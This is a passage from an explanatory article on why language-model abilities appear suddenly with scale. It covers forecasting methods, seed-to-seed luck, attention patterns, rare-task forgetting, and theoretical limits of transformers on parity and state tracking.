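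Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that models learn to follow before they learn to resist it. One question asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, models below the threshold gave 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question asked where heat does flow. They gave only 18 percent to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest the cause is double descent, a pattern in which a network's errors fall, rise and fall again as it grows.

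Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They ranked difficulty by the scores of the models below the threshold, then plotted those same models' scores. If small models tend to pick certain options regardless of the question, and this tendency is strongest at middling sizes, questions where such an option happens to be right will land in the easy group. Scores in that group will rise and then fall as the tendency strengthens and weakens, and scores in the hard group will do the reverse. Wu and Lo sorted questions the same way for three tasks without a sudden rise and found neither shape. But the tendency may be weaker on those tasks, so this check doesn't rule the problem out.

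The U shape on hard questions also depends on measuring probabilities. When Wu and Lo used accuracy both to sort the questions and to plot the curves, scores in the hardest group fell to nearly zero and stayed there.

Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the threshold. It fits one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third. It extends both curves to larger models, averages them, and converts the result into accuracy using the relationship between the two measures in the small models. The curve for easy questions is a polynomial of degree 5, which can bend several times, and the curve for hard questions is of degree 2, which can bend only once.

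On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' average accuracy missed it. The method also did better on question answering in Persian. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration in improvement.

The success depends on choices, including the polynomial's degree, that would be hard to make with results from only the smaller models. A polynomial of degree 7 for the easy questions, or of degree 4 or 6 for the hard ones, gave poor forecasts. Wu and Lo also used the complete accuracy curve to identify the threshold that determined which models to fit. When they ended the fit at about 2 × 10²² operations instead of 3.2 × 10²², the degree-5 version failed on MMLU, although a degree-3 version still predicted the rise.

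## Controlled training experiments: why small models miss a skill

Wu and Lo worked with models that others had already trained. Researchers who train their own can repeat a run with a new seed, examine copies of the model saved during training, or change how often a skill appears in the training text. These experiments can show what changes in a model around a threshold, but each question may take dozens of runs, so they are practical only with small models.

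### Luck near the threshold

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* begins with two simple tasks. In the counting task, a small transformer sees two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. It trains on sequences of length up to 30 and is tested at length 60. In the addition task, it writes the sum of two long numbers, starting with the last digit. It trains on lengths up to 35 and is tested at length 40. At each model size, the researchers trained models from 250 random seeds for counting and 200 for addition. They made the addition models larger by increasing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, each from 1 to 12.

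At many sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low one. Plotted across sizes, the counting scores for seed 93 show a sudden jump, while those for seed 205 form a nearly straight line. The same seed number produces unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so each curve is just one random draw per size.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead. Suppose a failed run always scores 5 percent, a successful one scores 90, and larger models succeed more often:

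| Relative size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 8 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

A laboratory that trains one model per size will most likely see scores stay at the floor through size 4 and jump at size 8. Models of sizes 2 and 4 can learn the task, but the chance that both runs fail is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent. The mean across runs rises more gradually, but no single model scores near 30 percent.

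The real addition results looked much like this. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs. The one exception was an abrupt improvement between two and three layers.

A mean over many seeds can also hide a change. In another experiment, the researchers trained models with 80 random seeds per setting to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb, which turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Moving the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in training fit both rules, so they don't determine which one a model learns. Models with three layers scored around 70 percent, which means they applied neither rule consistently. With six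 layers, most seeds scored 100 percent and some scored zero. If 70 percent of the six-layer models had scored 100 and the rest zero, the mean would have been 70 at both sizes and its plot would have looked flat.

On the counting task, the mean across runs fell and then recovered as the layers got wider. The successful runs kept improving with width, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding at intermediate widths.

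These results still show thresholds. In the addition task, no seed succeeded at the smallest sizes, and a cluster of successes appeared abruptly at three layers or two heads per layer. The researchers call this point the minimum capacity for the task. A majority of runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so someone who trained one model per size would probably place the threshold too high.

Some failures came from the network's architecture. One-layer models never learned to count beyond the lengths they were trained on, however wide the layer, although they were almost perfect within those lengths. If all 250 seeds fail at a given width, the true success rate at that width is very probably below 1.2 percent. This is good evidence that one-layer transformers trained this way have a ceiling, which adding layers removed.

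The two clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes smoothly as the model improves. Strict scoring therefore didn't create them.

### Relearning the exam format

The researchers imitated repeated training runs of a large language model by starting from two already trained models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using a different seed for each run.

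When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, nearly all the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10 percent, some still scored close to zero, while others reached the guessing level of 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, the models from all 80 seeds scored around or above guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level at 10 percent.

A score near zero on a four-choice test means the model wasn't giving a valid letter, so the split was mainly between models that had relearned the answer format and those that hadn't. The comparison between sizes is also uneven, because the larger model made five passes over the data and the smaller one made two. The paper's main text gives 80 seeds for both models, but an appendix gives 20 for the larger one.

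Loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster across the same seeds. Two runs can therefore predict text about equally well and still differ in whether they have a particular skill.

The random seed matters less for some skills. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how Pythia models with 14 million parameters learn to tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. Progress was much the same with every seed, although the attention heads that contributed most were in different layers depending on the seed.

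### Finding the right tokens to attend to

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a network when a skill appears. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 saved checkpoints per run.

Each test is a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying test, the prompt contains a string that ends in 9, followed by the same string without its last token, and the model should continue with 9. All ten seeds passed at 160 million and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some seeds never passed. Larger models learned to copy earlier in training on average, but the timing varied from seed to seed. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint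 and the next.

To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted part of the later checkpoint into the earlier one, a technique called patching. An attention head's pattern is a table of weights, S. The head uses it to combine the vectors, V, that represent what each token has to offer, so its output is S × V. The patching went as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the checkpoint just after the jump and record S for one head.
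2. Run the same prompt through the checkpoint just before the jump, but use the recorded S in that head. Its V and all the other weights stay as they were.
3. Measure how much the probability of the right token rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, then patch the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once.

Patching restored most of the skill. Before the jump, the heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy. Evidently, the earlier network could already use the right information once a head retrieved it, but its heads had not yet learned which tokens to attend to.

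Baherwani and colleagues got similar results on three more tests: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people a sentence refers to. They chose the 16 heads because patching them helped on that prompt, so selection accounts for some of the effect. But the heads weren't entirely specific to one prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance.

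Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different points in training. A score averaged over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than the score on any single prompt.

### A pattern that transformers did not find

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task with a known one. The model reads a row of random bits and writes a second row. Each output bit depends on a fixed set of input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model has to learn which input bits determine each output bit.

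The search gets harder very quickly as the row gets longer. The table shows what happened to one-layer transformers when each output depended on half the input bits:

| Input bits | Ways to choose half of them | Result after 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | learned |
| 16 | 12,870 | almost no progress |
| 32 | about 601 million | no progress |

With 32 bits, the models learned almost nothing except the two simplest patterns, in which each output depends on one bit or on all of them. The number of possible selections is probably only part of the difficulty, because longer inputs were harder in general.

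Baherwani and colleagues then steered the attention heads towards the right bits. With 16 bits and eight per output, the model now learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps. The earlier runs had failed because the model didn't find the right inputs, but a scaling researcher who saw only those runs might have blamed the architecture's ability to compute odd and even.

The same thing happened in a task with a very simple pattern, where each cell in a row changes based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Without the push, no transformer made progress on rows of 512 cells in 10,000 steps. With the push, progress began after about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row. These training runs were short, and longer ones might have succeeded without help.

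Changing the architecture also helped with the bit task. A transformer computes new attention weights for each input, while MLP-Mixer learns one fixed way of combining positions for all inputs. MLP-Mixer learned the bit task about ten times faster than the transformer. With 32 bits, only MLP-Mixer made any progress, while the transformer and five other designs, including Mamba and RWKV, stayed at the starting level.

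MLP-Mixer succeeded on the bit task, where the transformer's curve was flat. This suggests that architecture can move the threshold a long way, but there is no evidence that a transformer is incapable of the task in principle. The bit task suits MLP-Mixer unusually well because the relevant positions never change. On the neighbouring-cells task, MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer, probably because it had to learn the same three-cell pattern separately for every position. In ordinary text, the word a model needs could be almost anywhere, which favours attention that depends on content.

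The effect of model size in these experiments also depended on how the models were enlarged. Adding attention heads helped on both tasks, but adding layers did not. On an easier version of the bit task, with 16 bits and three per output, a one-layer transformer succeeded while those with 8 or 12 layers failed. On the neighbouring-cells task with many possible rules, one layer was not enough, and each increase in depth helped. A researcher who enlarged models only by adding layers would have concluded that scale hurts on the first task and helps on the second.

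### Why small models forget rare tasks

Du and colleagues got a small model above guessing on MMLU by training it on more text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that for some skills this can't work. They start from a common formula for loss:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

where the symbols other than N (parameters) and D (training tokens) are constants. Unlimited text removes the last term but leaves A / Nᵃ, which depends only on size. With the exponents they cite (0.46 for a and 0.51 for b), the formula implies that if a model has made the best use of its training compute, no model less than about a quarter of its size can match its loss, however much text the smaller one reads. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold for unlimited data. If it does, small models must be missing something permanently, and the question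 is what.

Huang and colleagues tested this with OLMo, an open family of language models, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They mixed ordinary training text with examples of two tasks that the models could not have seen before. For these tasks, they assigned each of 100 unrelated tokens a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third token that shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the training example "address analyze pony", "pony" means true. The other task is addition in which the total starts again from 0 after 99. They held back half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for testing, so a model that only memorised its training examples would fail.

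They varied how often the tasks appeared and trained each model on up to 210 billion tokens, in about 50,000 batches. For the comparison task, they plotted loss on the task against loss on ordinary text:

| Share of the training text | Examples per batch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | about 100 | all sizes follow nearly the same curve |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 10 | all sizes follow nearly the same curve |
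| 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | smaller models level off one by one, larger ones keep improving |

At the two higher frequencies, small and large models with the same general loss did about equally well on the task, which agrees with the shared loss curves that Du and colleagues found. At the lowest frequency in the table, this no longer held. The smaller models stopped improving, even though all the models saw each training example about ten times during the run. On addition, only larger models that saw the task often learned to handle new examples.

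Huang and colleagues explain the failure by competition for the network's weights. When a rare example appears, training adjusts some weights to suit it. The following batches contain mostly other material, and in a small network they pull the same weights back. By the time the next rare example arrives, little of the first lesson is left. Their simplest mathematical version has a single unit shared by a common and a rare task. If each update has step size η, the fraction of the rare lesson that remains after G updates on the common task is about

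e^(−2ηG)

With a step size of 0.01, 82 percent remains after 10 updates and 14 percent after 100. A larger network has spare units. Once it has learned the common tasks well, they produce only small corrections, so what it learns from rare tasks can build up.

Varying the spacing of examples tests this account. Huang and colleagues kept the total number of comparison examples the same but delivered them in bunches, between 1 and 100 batches apart. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps left the models worse at the task. This suggests that the total number of examples isn't all that matters.

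They also measured the direction in which training on ordinary text pushed the weights most involved in the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this push was on average almost exactly at right angles to the direction that would improve the task, so it interfered little with the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the two directions often overlapped by chance, by an amount that varied widely from batch to batch.

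### Frequency in place of size

The theory behind these experiments also predicts when more examples can make up for a smaller model. Huang and colleagues analysed a simple network with N units, each of which can hold one feature of one task. Training ends up keeping the N features with the highest utility, which is

utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces the error on it

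Suppose a common task makes up 92 percent of the data and a rare one 8 percent. The first three features of the common task reduce its error by 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so their utilities are 0.92, 0.23 and 0.10. The best feature of the rare task also reduces its error by 1, but its utility is only 0.08. It ranks fourth, so a network needs four units before it learns anything about the rare task. If the rare task's share rises to 25 percent, its best feature has a utility of 0.25. That ranks second, between the common task's first two features at 0.75 and 0.19, so the network needs only two units.

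Even a network with one unit could learn that feature if it trained on the rare task alone. The curve is flat because of the mixture of tasks, and more data in the same proportions doesn't help. When Huang and colleagues trained such networks for ten times as long, the networks still didn't learn the tasks that hadn't fitted.

The OLMo results are consistent with this. With one comparison example per batch, larger models did better even when every size had the same compute budget. Increasing the number to ten was enough to bring the small models back onto the same curve as the large ones. Huang and colleagues say only that raising a task's frequency might be more efficient than enlarging the model.

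### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why overall loss falls smoothly even if skills arrive abruptly. Under this hypothesis, a network learns separate pieces, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful quanta first, and their frequencies follow a power law, so a few are needed constantly and many only rarely.

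If quantum k is the kth most often used, and the share of predictions that need it is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then the share that need a quantum after the nth is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If the loss on a prediction is low when the network has the needed quantum and higher by a fixed amount when it doesn't, then a network that has learned the first n quanta has an excess loss proportional to that share. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters learns n = N/C quanta, so its excess loss falls as a power of N.

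With α set to 1 for easy arithmetic, a network that has learned 10 quanta lacks the quantum needed for 5.8 percent of predictions. That figure falls to 0.60 percent with 100 quanta and 0.06 percent with 1,000. Overall loss falls smoothly, but a network with room for 49 quanta lacks the 50th entirely. Only 0.02 percent of predictions need the 50th, so learning it barely changes the average loss.

Under the same assumptions, each skill has a threshold model size, and a skill that is ten times rarer needs 10^(1/(α+1)) times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured a fall in loss of about 5 percent for each doubling of model size, which corresponds to an α of about 0.07. With that value, a skill ten times rarer needs a model about 8.5 times larger. This prediction follows from the assumptions, and none of the experiments here measured it.

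*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) points out that most of the curves Michaud and colleagues plotted for single predictions in real text were smooth, and only some had abrupt improvements. Their theory can accommodate this, because a prediction that draws on several quanta should improve in several smaller steps, but that flexibility makes the theory harder to refute.

A smooth loss curve isn't strong evidence for the theory either, since other assumptions produce one too. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes learning as a network crossing a series of barriers. It derives a power law for the waiting times from the distribution of barrier heights, without assuming that skills are used with power-law frequencies.

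The Pythia experiments partly support the quantisation model. Michaud and colleagues had identified continuing a numbered list as one quantum in Pythia models, and Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that this skill appears abruptly, along with the attention pattern it needs. But the quantisation model assumes that skills are learned in a fixed order, while the Pythia models acquired this skill at different times depending on the seed. A more realistic version would probably give each skill a range of likely thresholds instead of a single one.

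### Applying the results to frontier models

The largest Pythia model in these experiments has less than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3. Baherwani and colleagues say that their tasks are elementary and that more sophisticated skills may work differently. Huang and colleagues didn't test models with more than about 4 billion parameters, or models trained on far more text than usual for their size.

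The results justify caution in interpreting a single flat curve at any scale, though nobody knows how often an unlucky seed or a lack of examples holds back a frontier model. More seeds succeeded as the addition and Pythia models grew, so frontier models have probably learned skills as simple as copying, regardless of seed. The seed could still determine whether a frontier model learns a skill that is borderline for its size.

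Checking this directly would take a lot of compute. If one run in ten succeeds, it takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Training GPT-3 that many times would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the compute used to train the largest PaLM model.

Adding examples of a missing skill takes much less compute. Ten comparison examples take up 40 tokens in a batch of about 4.2 million. But Huang and colleagues knew which skill they were adding and could generate correct examples automatically. For a skill such as recognising sarcasm, a developer would have to collect or write examples, and may not know how many the training text already contains.

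## Parity and state tracking: limits that can be proved

Extra examples were enough to teach a small model a rare task. But for some other tasks, theorists have proved that a transformer of a given depth must make mistakes once the input is long enough, no matter what text it trains on. These proofs, which concern very simple tasks, are the best support for the architectural-ceiling explanation.

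Parity is the task of deciding whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. The row 10110 has three, so the answer is yes. A person can solve it by reading from left to right and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. Stacked negations in a sentence pose the same problem, because only an odd number of them reverses the meaning.

State tracking is the general version of parity. Something has a state, each input changes the state by a fixed rule, and the task is to give the final state. In the shell game, for example, a ball starts under the second of five cups. Someone swaps cups 2 and 4, then 1 and 4, then 3 and 5. The ball moves to position 4, then to position 1, and stays there. A more practical example, from *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), is following the values of variables through a computer program.

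### One bit among many

Parity is awkward for attention because every bit matters equally. The weights in an attention head add up to 1, so each token's share tends to shrink as the input grows. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, turned this into a proof. If no attention score is larger than A in size, no token's weight can exceed about

e^(2A) / (n − 1)

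where n is the number of tokens. With A at 1, the limit is 7.4 percent for 101 tokens and 0.74 percent for 1,001. Later layers can magnify a small difference, but only by a fixed factor, because the network's weights and number of layers don't change with the input. Flipping one bit therefore changes the final output by at most a constant divided by n.

But flipping one bit always changes the parity, so on long strings the network must give almost the same probabilities whether the number of ones is odd or even, and its loss approaches that of random guessing. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, doesn't have this problem because it can flip its state at every 1.

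Hahn's proof assumes that every operation in the network is smooth, meaning that a small change in its input can't cause a disproportionate change in its output. The proof limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, since a network that always gave the right answer a probability of 50.1 percent would have perfect accuracy despite poor loss. Hahn did prove a limit on accuracy for hard attention, where each head reads only the token with the highest score. Fixing a small share of the bits can make all the heads attend to them, leaving the output dependent on only a few of the remaining bits. Flipping any of the others then changes the parity but not the answer. But practical transformers use soft attention, which spreads weight over many tokens. Hahn also notes that for any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that makes no errors up to that length.

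### A working transformer that training does not find

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, went further and wrote out the weights of a two-layer transformer that computes parity at any length. A marker occupies position 0, and the bits follow from position 1. On 10110, the network works like this:

1. The first attention layer averages over all six tokens and finds that three sixths of them are ones.
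2. Each position i compares itself with the number of ones, k, by computing max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 × max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1). This is 1 when i equals k and 0 at every other position, so only position 3 gets a mark.
3. In the second attention layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. Comparing them shows that the mark is at an odd position, so the number of ones is odd.

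The network actually works with these values divided by n, which doesn't affect the answer. It answered correctly on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but with low confidence, as Hahn's proof implies. When n is even, the value that determines the final probability is never more than 2/n² from zero, so the network gives the right answer a probability of at most 51.4 percent with six tokens and 50.005 percent with 100. Chiang and Cholak could make the network confident with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, but only by setting to zero a small constant that practical implementations include for numerical stability.

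They then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads, and none learned parity under any of the settings they tried. The reason can be seen in one weight of the handmade solution, which scales the count of ones and should equal 1. If it were 1.002, a count of 500 would become 501 and the answer would flip. As this weight moves away from 1, the loss swings up and down so fast that the local slope, which training follows, gives no useful direction.

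Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this problem extends beyond one construction. They measure a task's average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For the parity of n bits, it is n. For "is the first bit a 1?" it is 1, and for "are most of the bits ones?" it grows only as the square root of n. If sensitivity grows in proportion to n, then on long enough inputs even a tiny random change to the weights will change many of the network's answers, because the network has to amplify very small differences and a slight disturbance ruins the amplification. Good solutions therefore occupy small regions, surrounded by weights that perform badly.

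Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of a fixed length, from 4 to 30 bits. As the strings got longer, the minima in the loss got narrower for parity but hardly changed for three tasks less sensitive to single-bit changes in the input. Some runs learned parity on strings of 25 bits. Averaged over 39 successful runs, the loss dropped suddenly to zero just as the network became highly sensitive to changes in its weights. Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed, so this average doesn't show how often training succeeds.

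The theory describes very long inputs and networks that read in both directions, so it may not apply fully to left-to-right language models. Baherwani and colleagues found that transformers failed because they didn't find the bits that mattered. The theory adds a second reason for failure. In full parity every bit counts, so there is no subset to search for, but the weights still have to be almost exactly right.

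Whether a transformer can express parity depends on how precisely it stores numbers. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), transformers with a certain intermediate level of precision can solve only aperiodic tracking problems. Parity is periodic, because two ones return the state to where it began, so these transformers can't compute it at every length. This is compatible with the handmade network, because its margin of 2/n² takes more digits to represent as the string grows.

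### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Harder kinds of state tracking may be impossible at long lengths even with more generous precision. The argument compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output a 1 or a 0. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve under three conditions:

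- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- The gates are threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) a given number of their inputs are 1.

Parity is in TC⁰. In the first layer, one gate checks for at least one 1, the next for at least two, and so on. For 10110, the first three gates output 1 and the other two output 0. A final gate adds the odd-numbered outputs and subtracts the even-numbered ones. The result here is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, which means the number of 1s is odd. Longer strings need more gates but no more layers.

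Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that threshold circuits of fixed depth can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision, so such a transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰. They attribute this limit to processing all tokens at once. This makes training fast, but the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the transformer can perform in sequence, even when the input requires many more. They suggest that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit.

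The shell game with five cups is probably outside TC⁰. The order of the swaps matters, so counting them isn't enough. If the ball starts under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 takes it to cup 3, but doing the same swaps in reverse order takes it to cup 2. The problem can be broken down into a series of counting problems that shallow circuits can solve with three or four cups, but not with five.

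The five-cup problem is complete for another class, NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. "Complete" means that if TC⁰ contained the five-cup problem, it would contain every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. Most theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

The claim that a transformer can't track five cups therefore depends on all of these assumptions:

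- **Fixed depth.** The number of layers stays the same as the input gets longer.
- **Limited precision.** Each number inside the network has at most a constant times log n bits. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is stricter on very long inputs but may be generous on short ones.
- **Simple components.** The parts of each layer that process tokens separately need only a small amount of memory to compute.
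- **An immediate answer.** The model can't write anything and read it back before it answers.
- **Perfection at every length.** One network has to be right on all inputs, however long.
- **TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes.**

The fifth assumption matters most for scaling curves. A model that tracks up to 1,000 swaps perfectly, or gets 90 percent of longer sequences right, doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem implies that the model will make errors beyond some length, which is a much weaker claim than that it will score at guessing level. Merrill and Sabharwal add that such limits often extend to approximate solutions, but this takes a separate proof.

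### Combining swaps in pairs

A network can handle short sequences because it doesn't have to process the swaps one at a time. It can combine two neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement without first computing where the ball is. Eight swaps become four rearrangements after one round of combining, two after the second and one after the third. A thousand swaps take ten rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used this idea to prove that

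4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are enough for an input of n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. The result covers every task that a machine with a fixed, finite set of states can do, including parity and the shell game. By this formula, a suitable 32-layer transformer can handle 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can handle about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

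A similar method can determine whether a path connects two points in a network, which resembles chaining several facts together. Each round doubles the maximum length of the paths the model can detect. For a network of 128 points, 32 layers are enough, but the construction is far from practical because a network of n points also requires n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 2 million in this case.

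Adding width (longer vectors for each token) is a poor substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of the input length.

These proofs show that working weights exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on a version of the five-object problem in which every input is a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps. After each input, the model had to identify which of 60 possible arrangements was current. Each model trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 inputs, and its reach was the last position where it scored at least 95 percent. They recorded only the best seed at each size, so a typical run would do worse.

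The results fitted the theory well. With width fixed at 512, the number of layers d needed to reach n inputs was about

d = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

so each doubling of the length took about five more layers. With the depth fixed at six layers, each doubling of the width w added only about seven inputs:

n = 7.2 × log₂ w − 41.7

A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width, so increasing the depth from 6 to 24 layers quadruples it, as does increasing the width from 512 to 1,024. According to these fits, the extra layers raise the reach from about 23 inputs to 313, while the extra width raises it to only about 30.

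### A threshold that depends on the test

Larger language models usually have more layers, as in the GPT-3 family. If the fitted rule held for such a family, the shape of the scaling curve would depend on the length of the test questions. In this table, a pass means a score of at least 95 percent:

| Layers | Longest reach | 20 inputs | 100 inputs | 300 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
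| 6 | 23 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 12 | 55 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 18 | 132 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 24 | 313 | pass | pass | pass | fail |

With 300 inputs per question, the three smaller models fail and the largest passes, which looks like an emergent ability. With 1,000 inputs, all four fail, which could be mistaken for a limit of the architecture. Under the rule, the threshold is only about 32 layers for 1,000 inputs and about 80 for a million.

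Both explanations are therefore partly right. A model with enough layers can track state over inputs of any given length, as the phase-change explanation requires, but any fixed number of layers is too few once the inputs are long enough. Someone who claims a ceiling on state tracking should specify the input length and the number of layers.

The numbers in the table come from models trained only on this task. A language model sees few such sequences in training, so at the same depth it can probably handle only much shorter ones. The large counts from the theory, such as 262,000 symbols for 80 layers, are limits on what the weights could do and are a poor guide to what ordinary training achieves.

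### Writing down the state

A chain of thought removes the assumption that the model answers immediately, and lets it store the current state in the text. In the shell game at the start of this section, it would write 4, then 1, then 1 again. Each step requires only the previous cup number and the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of written steps changes what a transformer of fixed depth can do. Their 2025 paper gives a tighter limit for the second row of this table:

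| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | Every tracking task with a fixed set of states, and more |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For a thousand swaps, log₂ n is about 10, so a dozen or so written tokens would be too few in theory, while one per swap would be enough. Parity and five-cup tracking both belong in the third row. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that transformers with no limit on written steps can compute anything a Turing machine can.

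These constructions use slightly modified layer normalisation and idealised attention, in which each head divides its weight evenly among the tokens with the highest score. Extra precision doesn't seem to be essential. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a 2024 result in which written steps let fixed-depth transformers solve inherently serial problems even when their precision doesn't grow with the input.

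The theorems concern what a transformer can express, but written steps also make parity easier to learn. If the model writes the running parity after every bit, each new token depends on only two others, the previous parity and the next bit. Sensitivity then no longer grows with length, so the narrow minima in the loss should disappear. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found little sign of such minima even at lengths of around 300. The same reasoning is consistent with the gains from written steps on BIG-bench tasks such as tracking shuffled objects.

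Written steps are slow, though, because the model has to produce them one at a time. A thousand swaps take about a thousand forward passes. By the formula for depth, a 45-layer transformer with the right weights could do the same work in one pass.

### Loops and recurrence

A looped transformer gains depth without extra parameters by running its input through the same block of layers several times. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 proof covers such a network, which repeats a block of eight layers log₂ n times for an input of n symbols, then runs nine final layers. On an input of 1,024 symbols, it runs 89 layers using the weights of only 17. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that looping in depth still doesn't allow tracking to continue indefinitely, because a fixed number of loops gives a fixed depth.

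Enough loops don't guarantee that training will succeed, either. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a preprint, reports tests of small networks on five-object tracking. Ordinary transformers with two and six layers got at most 14.4 percent of length-40 sequences exactly right, even though they had trained on sequences that long. A looped transformer that ran its block once per symbol reached 68.2 percent at length 40 but zero at length 1,000. It had more than enough depth at both lengths, so the failure probably came from what it had learned.

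Recurrence carries the state forward from one token to the next, so the chain of computation is as long as the input. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer whose upper layers receive their own final state from the previous token. This model scored 97 percent on five-object tracking at eight times the training length, compared with less than 1 percent for an ordinary transformer.

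Zhang and colleagues also tried updating the state once every four tokens, so that the network could process some tokens in parallel. Accuracy on 64-bit parity stayed at 99 percent, but accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100 to 20 percent. This fits the theory, since a shallow network can add up a few bits in any order and pass on the result, whereas combining swaps in the right order takes more sequential steps. The drop also shows the tradeoff between parallelism and state tracking that Merrill and Sabharwal had predicted.

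*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* says that the most popular kind of recurrent design cannot track state. But *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* cites a proof that a recurrent design called GDN, with fixed precision and suitable settings, can track any system with a finite number of states. So for state tracking, changing the architecture can remove a limit that adding width would not.

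### Long multiplication without written steps

Language models are known to be weak at long multiplication, which looks like a long chain of dependent steps. *Faith and Fate* (2023) used it, among other tasks, to test how models combine simple operations. Merrill and Sabharwal report that the study found GPT-4 did worse on problems whose solutions involve longer chains of this kind. Too few layers would produce this pattern, but so would small errors that build up along the chain.

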